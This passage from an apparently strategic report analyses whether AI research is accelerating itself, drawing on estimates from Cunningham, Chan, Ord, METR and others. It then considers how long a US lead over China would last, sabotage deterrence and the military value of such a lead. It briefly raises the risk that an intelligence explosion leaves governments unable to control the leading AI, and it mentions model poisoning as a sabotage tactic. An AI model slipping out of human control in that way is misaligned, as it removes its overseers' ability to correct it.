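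Neither number is sturdy, and changing one input at a time can reverse the verdict:

| Change | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% | 9% |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

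These changes are plausible. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. They chose threefold growth in research effort partly because nobody outside the laboratories knows how spending is divided between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

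The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate, and it covers engineering tasks, which are only part of research. The survey also concerned Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to a different model, Opus 4.8. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. But METR has also argued that a gain of more than twofold for Anthropic's researchers is plausible.

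There is probably a rising trend that the average over 16 points doesn't show, since the latest models help researchers much more than those of early 2025 did. The claim that the loop is getting stronger is therefore better supported than the claim that it is still below the threshold, though it was more likely than not below the threshold during the period the calculation covers.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If a 1% gain from outside inputs leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to 0.36%, and so on, the total comes to 2.5%. As long as laboratories keep adding people and chips, a loop of constant strength 0.6 would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and the speedup would then level off. A laboratory that reports a doubled pace might therefore be describing either a self-sustaining acceleration or a strong but ordinary productivity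 gain.

### What full automation would do

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI is capable enough for AI research to keep speeding itself up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask what would happen once AI could do all the research. (Alan Chan, the lead author, is not the Chan who testified to Congress.) Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are among the co-authors, as are staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

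By one estimate, the computing power of a single frontier developer could run AI systems equivalent to 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands such a company employs now. This assumes that an expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If research effort doubles, efficiency eventually rises by about *r* doublings. After full automation, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effective workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of the workforce then leads to more than one further doubling, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

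Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Their average result implies that each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

The 90% intervals for *r* in the three subfields are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1, at which the loop fizzles out. The speed also depends on more than *r*. The averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output at any given moment, while standard models assume that output at most doubles, since researchers duplicate each other's work. If we impose that limit but keep *r* the same, the tenfold pace takes almost two years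 to arrive instead of a year and a half, a much smaller change than moving *r* below 1 would make.

Historical estimates of *r* could also be wrong in either direction. They come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some gains attributed to algorithms may have come from chips, which would make *r* too high. They also leave out most progress made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. And Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting published authors, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

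This *r* is nearly the same quantity as the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues set at 1, although the two studies measure research effort differently. With a return of 1.2, the productivity gain needed per point would fall from 15% to about 13%. With a return of 1.9, it would be about 8%, slightly below the 9% estimate. The two papers' conclusions are therefore closer than their tone suggests. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold, but they expect newer systems to be close.

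Diminishing returns are only one of the four frictions Chan and colleagues discuss, and the tenfold figure assumes that none of the others gets in the way:

- Research needs computing power for experiments and data for training. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own practice material and check the answers, but it is unclear how many other fields allow this.
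- Some tasks may resist automation. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be left over, or how much they will hold back the rest.
- Some processes take time no matter how many researchers there are. Frontier training runs can last three months or more.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows why the last of these matters. Most models of the loop treat improvement as continuous, so growth faster than exponential becomes infinite by a certain date, but real improvements arrive in steps. If every cycle takes at least three months, at most four fit in a year, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. Growth could become infinite in finite time only if the cycle length shrank towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. The normal result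 is then growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

This rules out the economists' strict version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability becomes infinite in finite time, more convincingly than the looser one. Four cycles a year could still produce enormous gains if each was much more productive than the last, and laboratories may be able to shorten the cycles by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Even without infinite growth, a country would have reason to worry if a rival's AI progressed ten times as fast for a year.

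Ord also points out that most of these models describe an explosion of efficiency, in which the number of copies of a researcher grows but their ability stays fixed. Smarter researchers might achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, so the models may understate the possible acceleration. But nobody has yet convincingly modelled the growth of intelligence.

### Whether a shortage of chips would hold research back

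If a laboratory added millions of AI researchers, they would have to share the same number of chips to run their experiments. This would be a minor problem if good ideas can make up for fewer experiments, but if every idea needs a large test, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which describes how readily laboratories replace one with the other when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra AI researchers can keep adding to progress on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on total research effort. An intelligence explosion on fixed chips would then require each improvement to make further ones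 so much easier that human researchers could have set it off on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and ran the numbers in two ways:

| What counts as an input | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | Strong substitutes |
| Experiments near the size of the frontier model | −0.10 | Almost perfect complements |

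(A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically no different from zero.)

The results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while frontier models grew so fast that testing an idea at full size became more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant price is that of computation, they behaved like firms that can substitute compute for researchers. But if it is the price of a full-size experiment, they spent a larger share on something as its price rose, which suggests they probably can't do without it.

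Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked good data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every firm and in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the difference is large for this question. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

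Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what will work at full size. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might become better at this than people are. But some important algorithms help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them, so progress stops when that compute stops growing.

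Their counterargument is that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for algorithms that don't depend on larger scale, and might find them.

Better models also earn more money, which laboratories could spend on chips to produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model but expect it to be slower than the software loop. It also depends on factories, electricity and local consent, and they cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. If computing power does turn out to be the bottleneck, AI progress can't get far ahead of the physical economy.

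### What the laboratories and outsiders measured in 2026

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published on 18 November. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The agents completed without help 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but 35% of those to launch training runs and 25% of those to write code for running models.

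OpenAI's account also describes where its research ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for initial training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November figures, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some also complained that the agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. AI seems to be taking over the execution of research well before the choice of what to research, though it contributed slightly more to ideas in the autumn.

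The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up AI research. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on a Chinese technology site, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code but that only 11.9% of code changes involved very little human interaction. Composite scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. OpenAI's internal index of self-improvement ability gave GPT-5.6 Sol 57.9% and the earlier GPT-5.5 41.7%, but 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks, the weights or the formula, so 57.9% can't be read as a percentage of progress toward any goal. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI's November system card rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in self-improvement.

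Outsiders have less access, and the most important check so far depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In November, METR published an 11-week assessment of the company based on confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports its main finding, that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, but found that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training on its own. It found no conclusive evidence of obstacles that would slow progress much over the following year.

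If the figures are right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (80% of the extra 0.9). This is a large effect and the best evidence yet that the loop exists in practice. A loop well below the threshold would produce the same effect before levelling off, and a loop that had only just crossed the threshold could look the same. Telling them apart would take several more rounds of improvement with inputs held steady, and no laboratory is currently doing that.

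*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, then redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, about two weeks before its planned stock market listing. Anthropic said the details could help competitors. METR's *Featured Research* says it takes no payment for risk assessments, though Anthropic and other developers give it access and tokens. The redactions are the more serious problem because outsiders can't check how METR got from the evidence to 80%. That figure therefore deserves less weight than the 1.9, and neither has been independently replicated.

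Agents working alone look less impressive in METR's other work. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped finding any after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding them at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Returns that fall this quickly suggest that running many more agents wouldn't add much, at least with the agents of mid-2026.

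Experiments in which AI modifies itself face a stricter test, since the improved system should also be better at making the next improvement. An automated research system called AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and kept seven successive improvements to its own software, which also helped on tasks it hadn't seen. Nobody has shown that the final version is better than the first at improving other versions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November preprint in which a model edited some of its own parameters and raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original model, so the gains didn't build on each other, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited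 settings, get better at producing updates. The studies don't yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. Chan and colleagues note that if recent trends continue, AI will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. The August 2025 estimates should rise somewhat after the METR result, since a near-doubling at one company came sooner than those forecasters probably expected.

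### Narrow and broad capability

The basic condition treats capability as a single quantity, but the loop only needs a model that is good at choosing training data, tuning learning algorithms and writing fast code for chips. AI research could keep speeding itself up even if the model learned nothing about why a missile's seeker fails in heavy rain, how a robot should grip a wet cable or how to get spare parts to a damaged port.

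Cunningham and colleagues split AI capability into two kinds. Narrow capability helps improve algorithms, so it feeds back into AI research. Broad capability produces value in the rest of the economy and doesn't feed back. Of the two, only narrow capability affects whether algorithmic efficiency can sustain its own acceleration. Broad capability accelerates only if a further requirement is met, which depends on how much it gains from each additional improvement in efficiency and whether that gain shrinks over time.

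Suppose the sum for the narrow loop is 1.2, as in the second case of the worked example. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13% less time than the last. But suppose each doubling also adds 19% less to broad capability than the one before, because the easy gains in robotics or logistics have already come. Broad capability then grows more slowly every month while research on AI goes faster and faster. (In the notation of the paper, the shrinking gain subtracts 0.3 from the sum of 1.2, leaving 0.9, which is below 1.)

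The main reason to expect such a gap is the speed of feedback. An agent that changes a training algorithm can run it, measure the result and try again, often many times a day, whereas one that changes a drone's design has to wait for someone to build and fly it. Chan and colleagues make the same point about biology, where evidence is slower to arrive, noisier and more expensive. Weapons engineering and logistics have the added difficulty that the most informative tests happen in war, against an enemy trying to make the design fail. AI can use simulations, but somebody has to check them against the real world.

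Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work that a computer can check, including software in general and much of mathematics, with some breakthroughs in areas like computational chemistry. That would matter for national power, most obviously in cyber operations, but AI's abilities would be very uneven across fields.

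There are two good reasons to doubt that the gap would last. First, a narrow system searching for better benchmark scores might discover a learning method that needs far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning after its release. Robotics, where data are scarce, could gain more from that than software would. Second, if AI research eventually requires judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, a system will stall unless it acquires that judgement, which would also be useful to a weapons laboratory. A narrow loop might therefore either stall or broaden, and a long acceleration that stayed narrow would be unusual. This argument is plausible but untested, and good judgement in machine learning research may not transfer to building engines.

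Present evidence doesn't settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. This is consistent with capability having grown mostly in narrow areas, but it fits equally well with firms being slow to adopt tools that would already help, as is usual with general-purpose technologies. The usual measures of AI progress don't help much either, because benchmark indices consist largely of tasks that a computer can score, where a narrow acceleration would show up first.

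Whether the acceleration is narrow or broad matters almost as much to the choice between frontier models and applications as whether the loop crosses its threshold. A purely narrow acceleration would satisfy the first link in the case for the frontier but weaken the third. The leading country would have extraordinary software and AI researchers, but it would still need engineers, test ranges and production lines to get better drones or robots. A rival with more of these would keep much of its advantage. A broad acceleration would also speed up the design of weapons, robots and supply chains, and the leader's remaining problem would be building things fast enough.

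If the acceleration starts in a few areas and spreads later, the delay determines how long existing applications keep their value. A government could watch for the spread by tracking physical results separately from benchmark scores, for example how often robots succeed in factories new to them, or how many prototypes it takes to turn a new drone design into a working drone.

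## How long a lead at the frontier would last

At the end of 2026, the best American models are probably six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. As long as both improve at about the same pace, that lead is useful but modest. If American models began improving much faster, a lead of the same number of months could mean a gap in capability as large as the one between 2023 and 2026 models.

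### The same lag at different speeds

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. At the pace of progress then, that lag came to 8 points on Epoch's capability index, or roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Suppose the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast, and the follower's does too when it reaches the same level four months later. In those four months the leader makes forty months of progress at the old pace. The resulting gap in capability is slightly larger than the one between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), which are 32 points apart on Epoch's index.

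A four-month lead amounts to 40 months of progress only if the leader keeps up the tenfold pace for all four months. On the growth path that Chan and colleagues consider, the leader speeds up gradually, so a follower four months behind would trail by about 20 months of progress when the leader first reached the tenfold pace.

The gap also depends on whether the follower accelerates on schedule. The table shows the gap a year after the leader accelerates (month 0), measured in months of progress at the old pace.

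| What the follower does | Gap after 12 months | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates tenfold in month 4 | 40 | Stays the same |
| Accelerates tenfold in month 10, six months late | 94 | Stays the same |
| Accelerates in month 4, but only fivefold | 80 | Grows by 5 every month |
| Never accelerates | 112 | Grows by 9 every month |

The follower loses nine months of progress for each month of delay. A chip shortage could delay the follower's acceleration, weaken it or prevent it.

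The usual measure of a lag would miss most of this. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has today, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to get what the leader has today. In month 4 of the example, a follower about to accelerate and one that never will both have a backward-looking gap of four months, but the first needs four months to reach the leader's present level and the second needs forty. Nobody can measure the forward-looking gap until the follower has closed it.

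If the acceleration ends, the leader loses most of its advantage. Suppose the leader returns to the old pace after a year because AI has found most of the improvements that its chips allow. A follower on the same path reaches that limit four months later, and by then the gap has shrunk from forty months to four. The leader would have held its full forty-month advantage for only eight months.

### Ways of catching up

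A follower doesn't have to discover everything itself. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument that adding chips and data brings diminishing returns, so catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, and distilling the leader's models can make it easier still.

Distillation transfers a model's behaviour on the questions the follower asks, but not the parameters, the training methods or the chips. It also doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't query, which matters most if AI is improving itself. As Chan and colleagues point out, developers use the relevant systems internally first, so a leader could complete months of automated research with a model that no rival has had a chance to copy.

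Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. In a joint British and American government evaluation, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model tested at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if the American models refuse to write attack code for the public, because a student model would then have no such answers to learn from.

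Theft of model weights (the trained parameters) transfers much more, because the thief gets the whole model as it was on the day of the theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, where level 5 means resisting the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes could raise a company to level 4 or 5. They base this argument on security assessments rather than a known theft, and they accept that AI might help the companies defend themselves.

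A thief still needs chips to run the model and people, or AI systems, that can improve it. The copy also goes out of date. If the leader is moving at ten times today's pace and the thief needs a month to get the stolen model working, the copy starts out ten months behind, measured at today's pace. That is much better than forty months, but the thief can keep the gap from growing only by starting an equally fast improvement loop of its own or by stealing again.

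Open-weight releases permanently give everyone the full model, but the developer chooses which models to release. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these releases probably do more to bring other countries close to China than to bring China close to the United States.

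Ideas spread through published research and through staff who change employers. A paper explains a method, and a researcher who changes jobs also remembers what didn't work, which can save the new employer many failed experiments. Neither gives the recipient the trained model or the hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took the flow of talent between laboratories and countries as one sign that no true race was under way in 2025, and they expect a race to bring more secrecy. Automated research would weaken both channels. People who no longer do the research would know less about how it works, and recruiting someone takes months, during which a leader at the tenfold pace would make years of progress.

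### Chips and export controls

None of these routes transfers computing power, so limiting rivals' access to it is an obvious option for a government that wants to preserve a lead. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

Having fewer chips hasn't kept Chinese laboratories far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative and the true ratio could be quite different. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap might have been smaller without export controls, but this comparison can't show by how much. The forecast that the gap could widen to nine months doesn't isolate the effect of export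 controls either, because better defences against distillation also contribute to the widening.

Chip controls could matter more once AI does the research, because chips would then determine the size of the research staff as well as the training run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day and that one AI researcher would use about 500,000 a day, which is enough for 20 million AI researchers. A rival that stole the same model but had a tenth of the chips could run 2 million. It would probably progress more slowly than OpenAI, so the gap could keep growing even after the theft, but it would still progress faster than it did before AI did the research. How far it lagged behind OpenAI's pace would depend on how much additional research effort speeds up progress.

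Export controls also work slowly, since they don't remove chips that a rival already owns. A government that waited until its own AI progress began to accelerate could do little about a rival whose progress was due to accelerate four months later. Governments therefore have to impose controls years in advance, without knowing whether an acceleration is coming, which gives the rival time to build its own chip industry. Better algorithms and methods of training across scattered machines also reduce the number of chips a follower needs in one place.

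For these reasons, controls seem more likely to lengthen a lead than to make it permanent. They would be most useful if an acceleration came soon, while the American advantage in chips was still large.

### What the measured lags measure

Most published estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported a lag of three months in general capability, and its estimate for early 2026 was four months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gave a range of four to eight months based on outside data.

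The institute's own tests focus on cyber attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

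Both gaps were narrower than in 2025, but they only describe the past. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on its cyber index in October. This lag and Kimi K3's poor results against the leading American models suggest that the gap may have widened again after April, although the tests differ.

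Public tests probably make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance. Even so, a correction of this size would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to seven or eight, close to the estimates that compare the two countries at the end of the year.

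The gap between open and closed models differs slightly from the gap between Chinese and American models, because some Chinese models are closed. The distinction made little difference in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI scored Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 152 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150. Kimi K2.6 was slightly behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

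The most important factor in the worked example is when the follower's own research would accelerate, and none of these figures covers it. A test of cyber attacks doesn't measure the ability to do AI research. Outside tests also exclude models that a laboratory uses only internally, where an acceleration would begin. We can conclude from this evidence that followers have kept within a year of the frontier under ordinary conditions, but we can infer little about how they would fare after the leader sped up.

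### Sabotage and the threat of it

A rival that can't catch up could try to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower would stand by while another turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expect states to threaten sabotage and want to turn these threats into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

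*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation that begins with cyberattacks and model poisoning and can end with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of attack alone might deter governments from pursuing provocative projects. This deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and disrupt it.

The paper cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage against North Korea, which built nuclear weapons anyway. Sabotage seems better at delaying a programme than at ending it, but in AI a delay could be enough to erase a lead. If an attack stops the leader for four months while the follower keeps working, a four-month lead disappears.

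In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis, a critic of the deterrence proposal, argues that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Chan and colleagues' estimate that a tenfold pace would take about a year and a half to reach supports this reply.

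Detecting that a rival has crossed the red line may be harder than responding in time. METR needed 11 weeks and Anthropic's cooperation to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's progress, and a foreign intelligence service would not have that cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja propose relying on espionage at first, and later on agreed inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are. They also think a somewhat vague red line can work, since the United States deters attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would trigger retaliation.

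Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the state carries on, because it forces the state to spend money on protection, encourages it to choose less alarming methods, and exposes its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. This is a reasonable defence, but it describes a policy that slows a determined leader rather than deterring it.

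Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves consideration but expect it to be temporary. Even if large data centres were attacked, better algorithms and chips would accumulate elsewhere until developers could pass the old frontier without such centres. They also worry that if AI projects become very hard to hack, missiles would be the only credible threat, and a government could fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced system was inside. A threat deters only if the other side already understands how seriously its rival takes the danger.

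Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates such risks, and that states without an agreed framework would act earlier and on worse information. That is a fair answer to the worry about mistaken attacks, but it doesn't address the point about algorithms and chips. However, they say MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

A leader also can't fully protect its lead from theft while keeping rivals confident that they could stop its project. Better security against theft also makes sabotage harder, and under MAIM, states are meant to avoid hardening their projects so much that rivals feel threatened.

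### Negotiated restraint

Supporters of racing often see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* gives illustrative payoffs for this view and then revises them:

| Outcome for one country | Racing view | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
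| Its rival races and it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

In the revised version, racing alone is worth less because winning may not bring dominance, and a race between both sides is worth less because of the risk of catastrophe. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, racing gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. A government that saw any chance of its rival racing would therefore do better to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put little weight on the exact numbers. They also think a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and that deterrence and agreements can lower the chance further.

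Such agreements could range from compulsory safety tests to a joint decision not to build AGI for now. Each side would need a way to verify that the other was complying, and the penalties for violations would have to outweigh the attraction of dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that there are few concrete proposals for penalties. Chan and colleagues urge governments to fund verification research before it is needed, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could help, since a state whose projects are vulnerable has more reason to accept inspections.

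If threats or treaties stopped frontier AI from advancing, countries would still compete to make better use of the AI they already had. Drones, robots and factories would then account for more of the difference in power between countries.

### Whether a brief lead would be enough

Even a large gap might not give a leader dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make any government less likely to keep control of the leading system, and a country can't dominate others with AI it doesn't control.

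But the leader may not need its lead for long. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that its rivals couldn't match, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. Today's gap is only a few months, but they worry that automated research could quickly widen it. Chan and colleagues also think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and give cyberspace as an example.

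A leader would be most likely to turn a brief lead into a lasting one by preventing the follower from accelerating, for example by disabling its data centres. In the worked example, the leader has four months to do this before the follower begins to accelerate. It would have six to nine months if its lead matched the estimate for the end of 2026. Either would leave very little time to build new weapons in large numbers, so the leader would depend mainly on cyber operations and on forces it already had.

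The trailing country could still retaliate with older AI. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, produced working attacks for about $1,000 each. It built them from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users.

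## Turning a lead in software into military power

The military power a country gains from a software lead of a few months depends on how much of the work has to be done at factories, shipyards and test ranges.

### Four routes and where they stall

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Models, chips, access to the target's networks | Stolen information, disabled systems | Patches, detection, backup systems |
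| Intelligence and planning | Sensor data, knowledge of the enemy | Located targets, better plans | Decoys, missing data, commanders who distrust the result |
| Design of new weapons | Models, simulations, test results | Designs and prototypes | Experiments and field tests |
| Mass production | Designs, factories, materials, energy, workers | Weapons in large numbers | Suppliers, construction time, training |

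Routes further down the table need more physical production. The routes also depend on each other. An AI may be excellent at recognising a submarine in sonar recordings, but somebody first has to build the sensors and put them in the right parts of the ocean.

### The Gulf War analogy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could be militarily decisive in *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could take military technology through a century of progress in less than a decade. He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour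 ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights.

At Aschenbrenner's rate of a century of progress per decade, each year of lead equals ten years of military technology, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce the gap between the coalition and Iraq in 1991. The American lead at the end of 2026 is six to nine months, which equals five to seven and a half years of military technology. That would be a real advantage, but much smaller than the coalition's. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down an opponent's military by hacking before anyone had deployed them widely.

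The coalition's lead was also in weapons already in service, with trained crews and full stocks of ammunition. A country that is 20 years ahead in designs still has to build the weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. And the coalition wanted only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It did so and left Saddam Hussein in power, where he stayed for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions would slow progress. He replies that no godlike advance is necessary, and claims that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Most of these ideas require manufacturing on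 an enormous scale, so his nuclear claim depends on an industrial explosion at least as much as on superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A strategic monopoly overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the mercy of the state that holds it. Only a monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, and the evidence that AI could provide one is much weaker than for subnuclear dominance.

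### Cyber operations

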